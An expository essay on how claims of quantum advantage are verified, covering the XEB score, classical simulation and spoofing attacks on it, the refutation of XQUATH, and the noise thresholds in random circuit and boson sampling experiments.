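# What disputes over verifying quantum advantage teach about validating claims of machine understanding

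## Quantum advantage claims and the score used to check them

A quantum computer achieves quantum advantage when it performs a specified task that no existing classical computer can perform in reasonable time. The physicist John Preskill coined the original term, quantum supremacy, in 2012. In 2019 a team at Google announced that its processor had achieved it, and groups at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and the company Quantinuum have since reported larger experiments of the same type. These announcements remain in dispute. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) describes an informal poll of quantum computing researchers in which fewer than half seemed to believe that it had been, though Hangleiter thinks it has.

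Much of the disagreement is about how to check the claims. If no ordinary computer can do the task, an ordinary computer will usually struggle to confirm that a quantum computer did it. The teams therefore relied on indirect tests, and other researchers looked for ways to pass those tests with little computation. People who claim that an AI system understands something also rely on a score or a second program to infer what they cannot inspect directly. The quantum case is useful to study because its claims are unusually precise and its main test takes one line of arithmetic.

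### Qubits, circuits and noise

A classical computer uses bits, each 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which are physical systems such as small superconducting circuits or single charged atoms. The state of n qubits assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every one of the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. Measurement returns one of those strings at random, and the probability of each string is the squared size of its amplitude. Because amplitudes can be negative or complex, contributions to the same string can cancel or reinforce one another. This interference makes some strings much more likely than others.

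A gate is an elementary operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes. A circuit is a sequence of gates, and its depth is the number of successive layers of gates. The most direct way to simulate a circuit classically is to keep all the amplitudes in memory and update them gate by gate. This is easy for 20 qubits, which have about a million amplitudes, but 53 qubits have about nine quadrillion. Google's team, Arute, Arya and colleagues (2019), estimated in *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* that no supercomputer of the time had enough working memory for more than about 49 qubits. Other simulation methods need less memory but more time.

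Real gates also sometimes fail. A circuit with a thousand gates, each with a 0.6% chance of error, runs without error about once in 400 attempts. Fidelity, the usual measure of how much such noise damages the result, is the overlap between the quantum state a device prepared and the state it should have prepared, on a scale from 0 to 1. When errors scramble the state thoroughly, fidelity is close to the probability that no error occurred, which shrinks exponentially as the number of gates grows.

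Early machines could therefore run only short circuits, which is why experimenters chose random circuit sampling. They draw a circuit's gates at random according to fixed rules, and the device must then produce bit strings with the probabilities that circuit assigns to them. Hangleiter calls the task nearly useless, but a small, noisy quantum machine can attempt it. Martinis and Boixo (2019) explain in *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* that random circuits also have no structure that a classical algorithm could exploit.

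### Execution and hardness

Hangleiter gives three criteria for a quantum advantage. The device must solve a task specified beforehand, and its operators must program it for the given input. The ratio of classical to quantum running time must grow with the size of the input, ideally exponentially. And the task as performed must be beyond every classical machine that exists at the time. None of these criteria is enough alone. For example, a five-qubit experiment would meet the growth criterion, although a laptop can simulate it. Growth is still necessary, because without it the next improvement in classical algorithms could end the advantage for good.

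An announcement of quantum advantage thus contains two claims that need different evidence. The execution claim is that the device carried out the stated computation to a stated accuracy. It concerns one machine over a few hours, and physicists support it as they would any laboratory result, with measurements, error bars and a model of the noise. The hardness claim is that no classical method can do as well with comparable computing resources. This covers programs that nobody has written yet, so measurement cannot settle it. The evidence is either that experts have looked for a fast method and failed, or that someone has shown a fast method would also solve another problem that experts believe to be hard. Either claim can fail while the other holds, because a device may accurately run a circuit that is easy to simulate classically, or run a hard one with too many errors.

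A verifier is whatever people use to check a claim, such as a score, a program, a second machine or a person. A café owner, for example, might want to know whether the staff collected the right money for everything they sold. Each evening the owner compares the cash in the drawer with the total on the till, and this comparison is the verifier. If someone entered the price of a coffee into the till as 2 euros when the menu says 3, customers pay 2, the till records 2, and the drawer matches the total. The check passes even though the staff collected too little, because the same wrong price went into both the cash and the total.

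The price list in the till is an example of shared structure, an assumption, computation, data source or design feature that both the claim and the verifier depend on, so the check can pass despite a fault in it. A cashier who serves a coffee without ringing it up and pockets the money also leaves the drawer and till in agreement. The cashier's method is a spoofer, meaning a procedure that scores well on a test without doing what the test should show. Counting the used cups and multiplying by the menu price would catch both problems, which a more careful count of the drawer would miss.

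### The linear cross-entropy benchmark

Google's verifier in 2019 was a score, the linear cross-entropy benchmark, or XEB. For a circuit on n qubits, let p(x) be the ideal probability of the string x, meaning the probability that a noiseless machine would return it. A classical simulation of the circuit supplies these numbers. Then

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x) over the returned strings) − 1

There are 2ⁿ possible strings and their probabilities add up to 1, so their average probability is 1/2ⁿ. If a program ignores the circuit and returns strings uniformly at random, the strings it returns also have this average probability in the long run, so its score is 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ − 1 = 0.

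An ideal sampler returns likely strings more often than unlikely ones, so the strings it returns have, on average, above-average probability. How far above depends on how unequal the probabilities are. In large random circuits of sufficient depth, the probabilities follow the Porter-Thomas law. Quantum Benchmark Zoo's *Cross-Entropy Benchmarking (XEB)* explains that the number of strings with probability t/2ⁿ falls off as e⁻ᵗ. An ideal sampler picks each string in proportion to its probability, which multiplies e⁻ᵗ by t. The average value of t among the strings it returns is therefore the integral of t²e⁻ᵗ from zero to infinity, which is 2. These strings are on average twice as likely as a string picked uniformly at random, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

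A noisy device scores between 0 and 1. If a fraction F of its strings come from the ideal distribution and the rest are uniformly random, it scores F × 1 + (1 − F) × 0 = F. In this noise model, the score equals the fidelity, apart from a difference that is negligible for large circuits.

One can do the whole calculation by hand for two qubits. Suppose a circuit gives the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 ideal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

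| Procedure | Average ideal probability of its strings | XEB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest sampler | 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365 | 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46 |
| Uniformly random strings | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always returns 00 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Returns 00 in 46% of runs, otherwise a random string | 0.365 | 0.46 |

The honest sampler scores only 0.46 here because the expected score of 1 comes from the Porter-Thomas law, which describes large circuits. Arute and colleagues give an ideal sampler's average score over random n-qubit circuits as 2D/(D + 1) − 1, where D = 2ⁿ. This is 0.6 for two qubits and almost exactly 1 for 53.

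The program that always returns 00 does no sampling, yet it gets more than twice the score of a machine that does exactly what the task requires. The XEB is an average over the returned strings, so a likely string raises it whether or not the unlikely ones appear in their proper proportion. The mixed program in the last row is arguably worse, since its score equals that of the correct machine and XEB alone can't distinguish them. A single repeated string is easy to spot, but *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (Aaronson and Gunn, 2019) points out that a device could return the k likeliest strings, all different, and score well while its output was far from the correct distribution.

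The trick would score even higher on 53 qubits. Under the Porter-Thomas law, the likeliest string has about 37 times the average probability, so a program that returned only this string would score about 36. But the string has to be found first, and Martinis and Boixo note that this becomes exponentially more difficult for a classical computer as qubits and cycles increase. A high XEB is therefore evidence of a quantum computation only if unusually likely strings are hard to find by other means, a hardness claim that no number of returned strings can establish.

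### Google's 2019 experiment

The experiment used 53 superconducting qubits on the Sycamore processor, a flat grid with links between neighbouring qubits. Two-qubit gates failed about 0.6% of the time and measurements about 4%. The deepest circuits had 20 cycles, each a layer of one-qubit gates followed by a layer of two-qubit gates. The team ran ten such circuits and collected 3 million strings from each. The resulting XEB was 0.00224, with an uncertainty of 0.00021. The team could not simulate the full circuits, so it obtained this figure from slightly simplified ones. *Quantum supremacy*, an October 2019 blog post by Aaronson, describes the output as something like 99.8% uniform noise and 0.2% the desired distribution.

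Measuring a score this small takes a lot of data. The statistical error of the XEB is about 1/√N for N strings, so it takes about 200,000 strings just to bring the error down to the size of the score. With 30 million strings, the error was about 0.00018.

Martinis and Boixo reported that the machine produced a million strings in 200 seconds and estimated that the world's fastest supercomputer would take 10,000 years to produce a similar output. The 10,000-year estimate has held up less well than the 200-second figure. Hangleiter says classical programs can now match the samples within minutes.

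Arute and colleagues framed their whole claim as a statistical test. They estimated that a classical computer with a million processor cores would need 5,000 years to do the noisy sampling at a fidelity of 0.001, and that the time would rise in proportion to the fidelity. Their null hypothesis was that Sycamore's fidelity was 0.001 or less, and they rejected it by six standard deviations. That result supports only the execution claim. The test treated the 5,000-year estimate, which turned out to be wrong, as a fixed number without an error bar.

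The ideal probabilities used to check the execution claim also depended partly on the chip being tested. To compute them, the team needed an exact mathematical description of every two-qubit gate, and it got these descriptions by fitting them to data from the same chip, with the gates running in parallel as they do in the full circuits. The score therefore measured agreement with the circuit as calibrated. The supplement reports that when the team substituted descriptions from more generic calibrations, the fidelity at 50 qubits fell from 0.009 to 0.005. This dependence is real but too small to invalidate the claim. Hangleiter concedes that the experimenters tailored the task to their hardware, but argues that calibration is a separate experiment, after which the set of gates is fixed and can express any circuit.

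### One number for two jobs

Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*, observed that experimenters had been using the XEB both as a proxy for fidelity and as a certificate of quantum advantage. The first use supports the execution claim, and the second supports the hardness claim.

The XEB can stand in for fidelity only if the output of a faulty run is uncorrelated with the ideal probabilities, as in the simple mixture of ideal and uniform strings above. This is plausible for random circuits because the gates that follow an error spread its effects over the whole state. Google's team also tested the score's sensitivity by scoring the strings from its device against a reference circuit that differed from the real one by a single inserted error. The XEB dropped by a factor of almost 100. Gao and colleagues agreed that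 the XEB can stand in for fidelity under such conditions. They expected it to overestimate fidelity by only a few percent in the experiments of the time, as long as errors occur independently across the circuit. Errors that cluster in particular places can make the gap between the two much larger, so experimenters have to check independence separately.

The score can also be low when the fidelity is high. Hangleiter's example, which works even for the two-qubit circuit, alters the ideal state by making the four amplitudes equal in size while keeping their signs (more exactly, their phases). Measuring the altered state gives uniformly random strings and an XEB of 0, yet its fidelity with the ideal state is (√0.5 + √0.3 + √0.15 + √0.05)²/4, or 0.87. For large random circuits the fidelity is π/4, about 0.79. Strings from one kind of measurement do not determine a quantum state, so a claim about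 fidelity assumes that the device would have done equally well under a different measurement. Hangleiter considers this assumption reasonable for physicists, because the extra gates needed for a different measurement had very low error rates, but admits that a cryptographer dealing with a dishonest vendor might not accept it.

The XEB is useful as a certificate because it applies to strings from any source. Fidelity compares quantum states, and a classical program has no quantum state to compare. Another option is to measure how close the distribution of returned strings is to the ideal distribution, but estimating that distance would take exponentially many strings. Gao and colleagues stress, however, that a certificate has to hold up against an adversary. An honest noisy device may well earn its score legitimately, but the certificate still fails if any classical program can reach the same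 score with little computation.

### An argument that spoofing is hard

Aaronson and Gunn gave a conditional argument that no fast program can spoof the XEB. They showed by reduction that such a program could be turned into a fast program for another problem, which looked intractable.

That problem is to estimate the probability that a given random circuit returns the string of all zeros. Anyone can guess 1/2ⁿ, the average over all strings, without examining the circuit. XQUATH is Aaronson and Gunn's assumption that no efficient classical program can do even slightly better than this guess. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Slightly better" means lowering the mean squared error by an amount of order 1/2³ⁿ.

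Now suppose someone has an efficient spoofer that takes a circuit and returns k different strings whose average ideal probability is b/2ⁿ, for some b greater than 1. (Its XEB is then b − 1.) One can use it to estimate the all-zeros probability of a random circuit C:

1. Pick a string z at random. Wherever z has a 1, add a NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, to that qubit at the end of C. The new circuit, C′, returns z with exactly the probability that C returns all zeros.
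2. Run the spoofer on C′.
3. If z is among the k strings, guess b/2ⁿ. If it is not, guess 1/2ⁿ.

C′ is as random as C and does not reveal z, so the spoofer's choice of strings is independent of z. The chance that z is among the k strings is therefore k/2ⁿ. When it is, the higher guess lowers the squared error by at least (b − 1)²/2²ⁿ on average. Otherwise, the guess is the blind one and the error is unchanged. A spoofer that always succeeds therefore gives an overall improvement of at least k(b − 1)²/2³ⁿ. Once k reaches about 1/(b − 1)², this improvement is large enough to contradict XQUATH. If XQUATH is true, then, no efficient spoofer exists. The strings must differ because k copies of one likely string would include z with probability only 1/2ⁿ.

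The argument still holds with noise, but noise pushes b closer to 1 and raises the number of strings required. For Google's largest circuits b was about 1.002. Aaronson and Gunn calculated that 4 million strings would be enough to pass a threshold of 1.001 with the reliability their theorem requires, and Google's team had 30 million. In his blog post, Aaronson added that the theorem helped to explain why the first critics had proposed better ways to simulate circuits in general, and none had proposed an attack on the score itself.

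How much reassurance this gives depends on XQUATH. Aaronson and Gunn described it as quite strong and listed its truth as an open problem, and it later failed for important families of circuits. Even if XQUATH held, the theorem could not have shown that 53 qubits in particular were beyond a supercomputer, because it is about growth, in the sense of Hangleiter's second criterion. Aaronson and Gunn acknowledged the difficulty of applying complexity theory to finite experiments, in which b − 1 soon becomes tiny as circuits get larger.

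### Later experiments

Google and other teams later ran larger circuits with lower error rates. In the list below, the scores for the two earlier USTC runs come from Gao and colleagues. The other scores are round figures from Hangleiter, which cover XEB and fidelity estimates together.

- USTC, 2021: 56 qubits, depth 20, XEB 0.000662, in *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021).
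- USTC, published in 2022: 60 qubits, depth 24, XEB 0.000366.
- Google, 2023: 70 qubits, depth 32, around 0.001, in *Phase transition in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023).
- USTC, 2025: 83 qubits, depth 32, around 0.001.
- Quantinuum's H2, 2024: 56 qubits, depth 20, around 0.1, described by DeCross, Haghshenas and colleagues (2024), in *The computational power of random quantum circuits in arbitrary geometries*.
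- Quantinuum's Helios, 2025: 98 qubits, depth 26, around 0.1, described by Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025), in *Helios*.

The jump from 0.001 to 0.1 reflects a different kind of hardware. Quantinuum's qubits are charged atoms that the machine moves around, so any two can share a gate. On a flat grid, only neighbouring qubits can share a gate, so entangling the whole state takes more gates and introduces more errors. Quantinuum's gates also make fewer errors. DeCross and colleagues put the two-qubit fidelity of H2 at 99.843%, and Ransford and colleagues report an average two-qubit error of 0.079% for Helios, about half that of H2.

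In exchange, H2 is much slower. According to *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025), it needs 80 milliseconds for a layer of two-qubit gates that takes Google's chips 20 nanoseconds. Quantinuum's team therefore collected only 20 to 100 strings from each H2 circuit, compared with at least 500,000 per circuit in Google's 2019 experiment, and spread the work over hundreds of circuits. A score near 0.1 makes this feasible, since about 100 strings in total are enough to bring the statistical error down to the size of the signal. The same study finds that using so many different circuits makes it easier than in Google's experiment to tune the work improperly towards the desired result, and harder for others to notice if someone has. There are also too few strings per circuit to test whether their distribution is the right one.

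## How classical programs reached the score by cheaper routes

Two kinds of classical program have challenged Google's 2019 result. A simulator does the same task as the quantum computer, returning strings from a state of comparable fidelity. A fast enough simulator refutes the hardness claim but not the execution claim. A spoofer is designed to achieve the score while skipping most of the computation. It can make the XEB useless as a certificate even if the task remains as hard as ever. People often confuse the two because both can match a quantum computer's score, but they call for different remedies. Adding qubits usually defeats a simulator, while some spoofers' scores improve relative to a noisy device's as circuits grow.

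### Simulating the 2019 circuits

IBM replied the same month Google announced its result. Google's team had assumed that the amplitudes of 53 qubits would not fit in a supercomputer's working memory, so it estimated the running time of a slower method. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault (2019) proposed keeping them on disk instead. At eight bytes each, nine quadrillion amplitudes take up about 72 petabytes, and Summit, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had enough disk space for that. IBM put the running time at two and a half days, compared with Google's 10,000 years. The simulation would also have had high fidelity, far above Sycamore's 0.002. IBM never ran it, so both running times are estimates.

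The programs that did reproduce the experiment used tensor networks. A tensor is a table of numbers with several indices. A two-qubit gate, for example, is a table with four indices, two for the input qubits and two for the output qubits. Gates that share a qubit share an index, so the circuit becomes a network of tables. To find the amplitude of one output string, a program multiplies the tables together and sums over every shared index. Doing these sums in a bad order creates enormous intermediate tables. Even with a good order, the amount of computation grows exponentially with how densely connected the network is.

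In *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, Pan and Zhang (2021) used 60 graphics processors (GPUs) for five days to compute the exact probabilities of 2 million strings from the 53-qubit, 20-cycle circuits. This did not yet solve the sampling problem, because the strings were correlated and the task calls for independent draws. But it was enough to pass the test, because, as Gao and colleagues explain, one can pick the likeliest strings from such a list and mix them with random ones. Under the Porter-Thomas law, the 250 likeliest of 2 million strings have on average about ten times the mean probability. Mixing just those 250 with a million random strings would raise the XEB to 0.002.

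Later that year Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Solving the sampling problem of the Sycamore quantum circuits*, produced about a million independent samples with a fidelity of 0.0037, higher than Google's, in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024) reports a run on 1,432 GPUs that was seven times faster than the quantum processor. These programs sampled from an approximation to the right quantum state, which directly refutes the claim that the 2019 circuits were hard to sample from classically.

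How much classical programs had refuted by 2022 depended on which resource was measured. Aaronson (2022), in *Summer 2022 Quantum Supremacy Updates*, judged that Google's machine probably still won on energy or total operations, but no longer on running time if the classical side could rent enough processors. Aaronson added that the experimenters could regain the lead with about 72 qubits and a circuit depth of 30 to 40. Google and USTC then ran experiments with 70 and 83 qubits, respectively, at depth 32, and according to Hangleiter, nobody has simulated either one.

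### Why a low fidelity saves so little

A target fidelity of 0.002 reduces the computation a classical simulation needs by a factor of only about 500, even though 99.8% of the output can be noise.

The saving comes from cutting a few connections in the tensor network. Each connection stands for a sum over the values of a shared index. If a program fixes those values instead of summing over them, the circuit's final state becomes a sum of M partial states, one for each combination of values. Suppose that computing all M costs about as much as simulating the whole circuit. In a random circuit the partial states are almost perpendicular to one another and about equally large, so each has 1/M of the total probability. A program that adds up only m of them gets a state with total probability m/M, and its fidelity with the full state, after rescaling, is

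(m/M)² ÷ (m/M) = m/M

The program therefore does m/M of the work and gets a fidelity of m/M. If the work doubles with every added qubit, reducing it by a factor of 500 makes up for about nine qubits.

Hangleiter regards this proportional saving as the best anyone has found for simulators, and would count anything better as major progress. The saving explains why classical computers matched the 2019 experiment but not the next ones. Computing a single output probability of the 2019 circuits takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. By one estimate, simulating the whole of USTC's 56-qubit experiment at its low score would take 1.4 × 10²² operations, or a few days on thousands of GPUs, which is feasible, but nobody has done it.

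### Aiming at the score instead

In 2019 Aaronson remarked that the critics had proposed no attack on the XEB itself. The following May, Barak, Chou and Gao (2020) proposed one in *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits*. Their program uses light cones. The light cone of an output qubit is the set of input qubits that can influence it through the circuit's gates. In a shallow circuit the light cone is small, so a classical computer can easily calculate the probability that the output qubit comes out as 1.

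The program chooses output qubits whose light cones do not overlap, computes the probability for each, and draws those bits accordingly. It sets all the other bits by coin flip. For a circuit of depth d with fully random two-qubit gates and light cones of at most L qubits, the average XEB is at least

(1 + 15⁻ᵈ)^(n/L) − 1

with n/L rounded down to a whole number. For 1,000 qubits in a row and two layers of gates, L is 4 and the guaranteed score is about 2. (An honest sampler would score far higher on such a shallow circuit.) At depth 20, 15⁻ᵈ is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ and the light cones cover most of Google's chip, so the method is useless there. Barak and colleagues acknowledged that they fell short of the experiment. They had shown only that a program could get a nontrivial score without simulating the circuit, which nobody had demonstrated for circuits of growing depth on a grid.

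Gao and colleagues, a team that again included Barak, Chou and Gao, then found a method that works at the depth of the experiments. Gao and colleagues built it up in these steps:

1. Draw a line across the chip that divides the 53 qubits into two groups of about 27 or fewer, and leave out every two-qubit gate that crosses it. The circuit falls into two unconnected pieces.
2. Simulate each piece exactly. A piece with 27 qubits has 134 million amplitudes, which fit easily on one GPU.
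3. Instead of sampling from the resulting distribution, return only its likeliest strings. The distribution is weakly correlated with the ideal one, so a string that is likely in the cut circuit tends to be somewhat likelier than average in the real one. Choosing from the top amplifies this correlation.

Step 3 can backfire if a few strings are likely in the cut circuit by accident but unlikely in the real one. To prevent this, the program can replace the missing gates with complete noise, which amounts to averaging over many versions of the cut circuit. The program can keep up to about 10,000 strings from each half with hardly any change in the score. These combine into up to 100 million different strings, so a rule against repeated strings would not stop the program.

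| | Google 2019 | USTC, 56 qubits | USTC, 60 qubits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XEB of the device | 0.00224 | 0.000662 | 0.000366 |
| XEB of the spoofer | 0.000185 | 0.0000818 | 0.00000775 |
| Spoofer's share of the device's score | 8% | 12% | 2% |
| Time on the quantum processor | 600 seconds | 1.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Time for the spoofer on one GPU | 0.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
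| USTC's estimate for a supercomputer simulation | 15.9 days | 8.2 years | 48,000 years |

The scores rise somewhat with more time. The published version from 2024 reports 12.3% of Google's score after 50 seconds and 5% of the second USTC score after 4 seconds. The spoofer scored below all three devices throughout. Gao and colleagues also tested it on circuits modelled on the experiments, but with random values for some rotation angles that the hardware had fixed, and found that Google's choice of one-qubit gates made the attack less effective. Even so, if the score certifies that someone ran the circuit, a program that discards all the entanglement between two halves of the chip should not get close to a tenth of that score in under a second.

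### Why disconnected pieces score well

The attack succeeds because XEB and fidelity behave differently when small systems combine into a larger one. Suppose a machine consists of ten separate blocks of qubits. The machine is in the right state only if every block is, so the fidelities multiply. The ideal probabilities of the blocks' strings multiply too, but the XEB formula subtracts 1 at the end. If block i alone has a score of χᵢ, then the machine's total is

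XEB = (1 + χ₁)(1 + χ₂) … (1 + χ₁₀) − 1

For small scores, the whole machine's XEB is roughly the sum of its blocks' XEBs. If each of ten blocks has a fidelity and an XEB of 0.01, the machine has an XEB of 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or about 0.105, and a fidelity of 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Its score is about ten times that of any single block, although its state has almost no overlap with the intended one. A block that returns random bits multiplies the fidelity by almost zero but leaves the XEB unchanged.

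Real circuits have gates between the blocks, and omitting them lowers the spoofer's score. Gao and colleagues compare this loss with the loss from noise. A noisy device has errors everywhere, and each added qubit brings more of them. The spoofer's errors all lie along one line, where their effects overlap and partly cancel, and qubits far from the line are affected less. As the circuit gets wider at a fixed depth and a fixed error rate per gate, the device's XEB therefore drops quickly, while the spoofer's generally improves. For qubits in a row with fully random gates, the team found that a spoofer whose running time grows only in proportion to circuit size beats every noisy device on average, however low its error rate, once there are enough qubits.

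This means that someone who sees only the strings can't infer fidelity from the score. The experimenters still can, as long as they have checked that their errors are independent and spread evenly across the chip, because the spoofer works by violating that condition.

### The failure of XQUATH

Aaronson and Gunn's argument that spoofing is hard depends on XQUATH, the assumption that no efficient estimate improves on the blind guess of 1/2ⁿ by order 1/2³ⁿ in mean squared error. The 2021 preprint by Gao and colleagues reported that their results "appear to refute XQUATH, at least in some instances". The published version claims the refutation for circuits whose one-qubit gates are fully random. *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling* (Aharonov, Gao and colleagues, 2022) formally proved the refutation by another route, which also explains where the assumption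 went wrong.

That route describes a quantum state by its Pauli operators instead of its amplitudes. A Pauli operator assigns each qubit one of the letters I, X, Y or Z. I means the qubit is ignored, and the other three are different ways of measuring it. For n qubits, the average results of all 4ⁿ joint measurements determine the state. Each layer of gates turns these averages into combinations of the previous ones. The probability of an output string is then a sum over Pauli paths, which are sequences with one Pauli operator for each stage of the circuit.

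The path that consists entirely of I's contributes exactly 1/2ⁿ, the blind guess. To improve on it, a program can add a single further path, such as one that follows a Z on one qubit through the whole circuit. Averaged over random circuits, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so including this path lowers the mean squared error by the average of its square. If the two-qubit gates are fully random, each gate spreads any operator other than I evenly over the 15 possible ones on its two qubits, and the path keeps 1/15 of its squared size per layer. The improvement is therefore

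15⁻ᵈ / 2²ⁿ

This is larger than 1/2³ⁿ whenever 15ᵈ is smaller than 2ⁿ, that is, when the depth is less than about a quarter of the number of qubits. Circuits on a square grid need a depth of only about √n to become thoroughly scrambled, so for large n the assumption fails for the kind of circuit it was meant to cover. At 53 qubits the limit is a depth of about 13, and Google ran 20 cycles, so this one path would not have been enough there. But XQUATH is a claim about what happens as n grows, so a counterexample for large n is enough to refute it.

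Aaronson and Gunn's theorem is still valid, but without its premise it gives no reason to think that spoofing is hard. The failure of XQUATH does not by itself produce a spoofer that matches Google's score, because the reduction turns spoofers into estimates but not estimates into spoofers. Gao and colleagues considered rescuing the assumption by requiring a larger improvement, but found that their program would still meet a requirement that shrinks exponentially with depth at a suitable constant rate. In the one-dimensional case, a quantum device without error correction could not meet a much stricter requirement either.

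The evidence that noiseless sampling is hard does not depend on XQUATH. Aharonov and colleagues recount several proofs that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse if a fast classical program could sample accurately enough from ideal random circuits. Most complexity theorists expect no such collapse. But these proofs do not cover devices as noisy as the ones in the experiments.

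### Noise that stays constant

Pauli paths also led to a much broader result about noisy machines. If noise of strength γ acts on every qubit after every layer, each path's contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ for every letter other than I. With γ at 1%, a path with 500 such letters contributes 0.7% of what it would without noise. Aharonov and colleagues therefore add up the paths with few such letters and drop the rest. Most of the paths they keep contribute nothing, and they list the others efficiently enough that the running time is polynomial in the number of qubits and in the required accuracy.

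The resulting program samples from nearly the same distribution as the noisy device. This is a stronger result than spoofing the XEB, because no statistical test can tell M strings from the program apart from M strings from the device, and the program's running time grows only polynomially with M. Replacing the XEB with a better score therefore would not distinguish them. *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits* (Schuster, Yin and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach beyond random circuits. Its algorithm estimates average measurement results for any noisy circuit on most inputs, and it can sample in slightly more than polynomial time when the output is spread over enough strings.

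Aharonov and colleagues stated clearly that their theorem does not address existing experiments. The exponent in the running time is of order 1/γ, so an error rate γ of 0.5% gives an exponent in the hundreds. For n qubits, the proof needs a circuit depth of at least order log n, so that the output is well spread out. It also needs gates more random than those on Google's and USTC's chips, although it covers a closely related gate set. Finally, it assumes that the error rate stays constant as n grows without limit. Hangleiter objects to this last assumption because error rates currently depend on engineering, which has improved as machines have grown, and error correction should keep lowering them. On this view, an error rate that falls in proportion to 1/n reasonably describes the machines people are building, and the theorem does not apply to that case.

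Whether random circuit sampling has a lasting advantage thus depends on which limit one takes. If machines gain qubits but the qubits don't improve, it almost certainly doesn't. Few people plan to build such machines, but the result rules out the hope that adding more qubits of the same quality would settle the question.

### The same weakness in other experiments

Boson sampling is another candidate for quantum advantage. Experimenters send photons through an optical network and record which outputs, called modes, they emerge from. Several teams supported their claims with a logarithmic cross-entropy, the average logarithm of the ideal probabilities of the recorded outcomes. Oh, Jiang and Fefferman (2022) knew of no theoretical evidence that a high score is hard to reach, and in *Spoofing cross entropy measure in boson sampling* they describe a simple way to reach one. Their program generates,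 say, ten random outcomes for every one it needs. It rates each outcome by multiplying the probabilities of what happens at each mode on its own, which are easy to compute, so it never calculates the ideal probability of a complete outcome. It then keeps the outcomes with the highest ratings.

In a small case with 16 modes and 4 photons, this program scored higher than a perfect boson sampler when it kept one outcome in 100 or 1,000. On the intermediate sizes that one experimental team had used as evidence, keeping one outcome in ten was enough to beat the device over a wide range of photon numbers. Nobody can compute the score for the largest experiments, so Oh and colleagues tried a related task that is easy to simulate. There, the program's lead over a perfect sampler disappeared as the system grew. They still expected the program to stay ahead of near-future experiments, because real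 devices score well below a perfect sampler. They stressed that none of this makes boson sampling easy to simulate. Separate work has since simulated boson sampling experiments, and Hangleiter counts only one, a very recent one, that nobody has simulated.

Another group of researchers had proposed a new score, the system linear cross-entropy score (sXES), for a more structured type of circuit in which a random block of gates is followed by the same block in reverse. It looked safer than the XEB because every random gate occurs more than once, so contributions from different Pauli paths can be correlated and the existing attack could not be applied directly. The hardness argument again depended on an assumption, called sXQUATH. *Classically Spoofing System Linear Cross Entropy Score Benchmarking for Sublinear-Depth Circuit* (Tanggara, Gu and Bharti, 2024) showed that an estimate from a single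 well-chosen Pauli path still beats the blind guess, which refutes sXQUATH for circuits with one such pair of blocks whose depth grows more slowly than the number of qubits. The same estimate spoofs the score of any device whose noise exceeds a certain threshold. The result does not cover less noisy devices or circuits with several pairs of blocks.

sXES had a new formula and a new assumption, but it still rewarded correlation with the ideal probabilities, and the assumption still said that even a minute correlation is hard to get. A Pauli path provides one cheaply in both cases.

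### The noise threshold

The best defence of the experiments is that XEB is a good estimate of fidelity when the error rate is low enough. Let ε be the error rate per qubit and layer, so that εn is the expected number of errors in one layer. Hangleiter describes a sharp transition at a constant c*, which depends on the layout of the qubits and the gates. If εn is below c*, XEB and fidelity both fall with depth d as e^(−εnd). If εn is above c*, fidelity keeps falling at this rate, but XEB falls only as e^(−κd), where κ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of qubits. The ratio of XEB to fidelity then grows exponentially with depth. Spoofers exploit this difference by accepting a very large error along a few connections, which still leaves them part of the score.

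Google's later experiment was well below the threshold, which its team checked explicitly. The 2019 experiment was right at the threshold. USTC's machines had error rates similar to Google's, and Quantinuum's had much lower ones. The threshold can be computed for any family of circuits, but only if the noise is local and does not depend much on the circuit. The experimenters tested these assumptions at length, but someone who receives only the strings has to trust their results.

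The threshold also allows a comparison without using fidelity. On Google's and USTC's circuits, the spoofers of Gao and colleagues have a decay rate κ between 0.4 and 0.5 per layer, while the devices have had rates εn between 0.2 and 0.4. Dividing the natural logarithm of each score in the table above by the circuit's depth, and dropping the minus sign, roughly recovers these figures, with 0.31, 0.37 and 0.33 for the devices and 0.43, 0.47 and 0.49 for the spoofer. Because scores fall exponentially with depth at these rates, small differences in rate produce large differences in score on deep circuits. Google's 70-qubit experiment, with a score of around 0.001 at depth 32, has a rate of about 0.22. At that depth a spoofer with a rate between 0.4 and 0.5 would score between 0.0000001 and 0.000003, so the device would be ahead by a factor of several hundred to several thousand, compared with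 12 in 2019.

Hangleiter conjectures that there is a lowest rate, κ*, that no efficient classical program can beat. If so, devices with fewer errors per layer than κ* have an advantage on the XEB itself. Hangleiter calls it an open question whether current machines are below κ*. Unlike c*, which can be calculated from the circuits, κ* is a guess about all possible programs, much as XQUATH was. The evidence for κ* is that no published spoofer does better than about 0.4. People have worked on spoofers for only a few years, so this is decent evidence that present machines are ahead but weak evidence that they will stay ahead.

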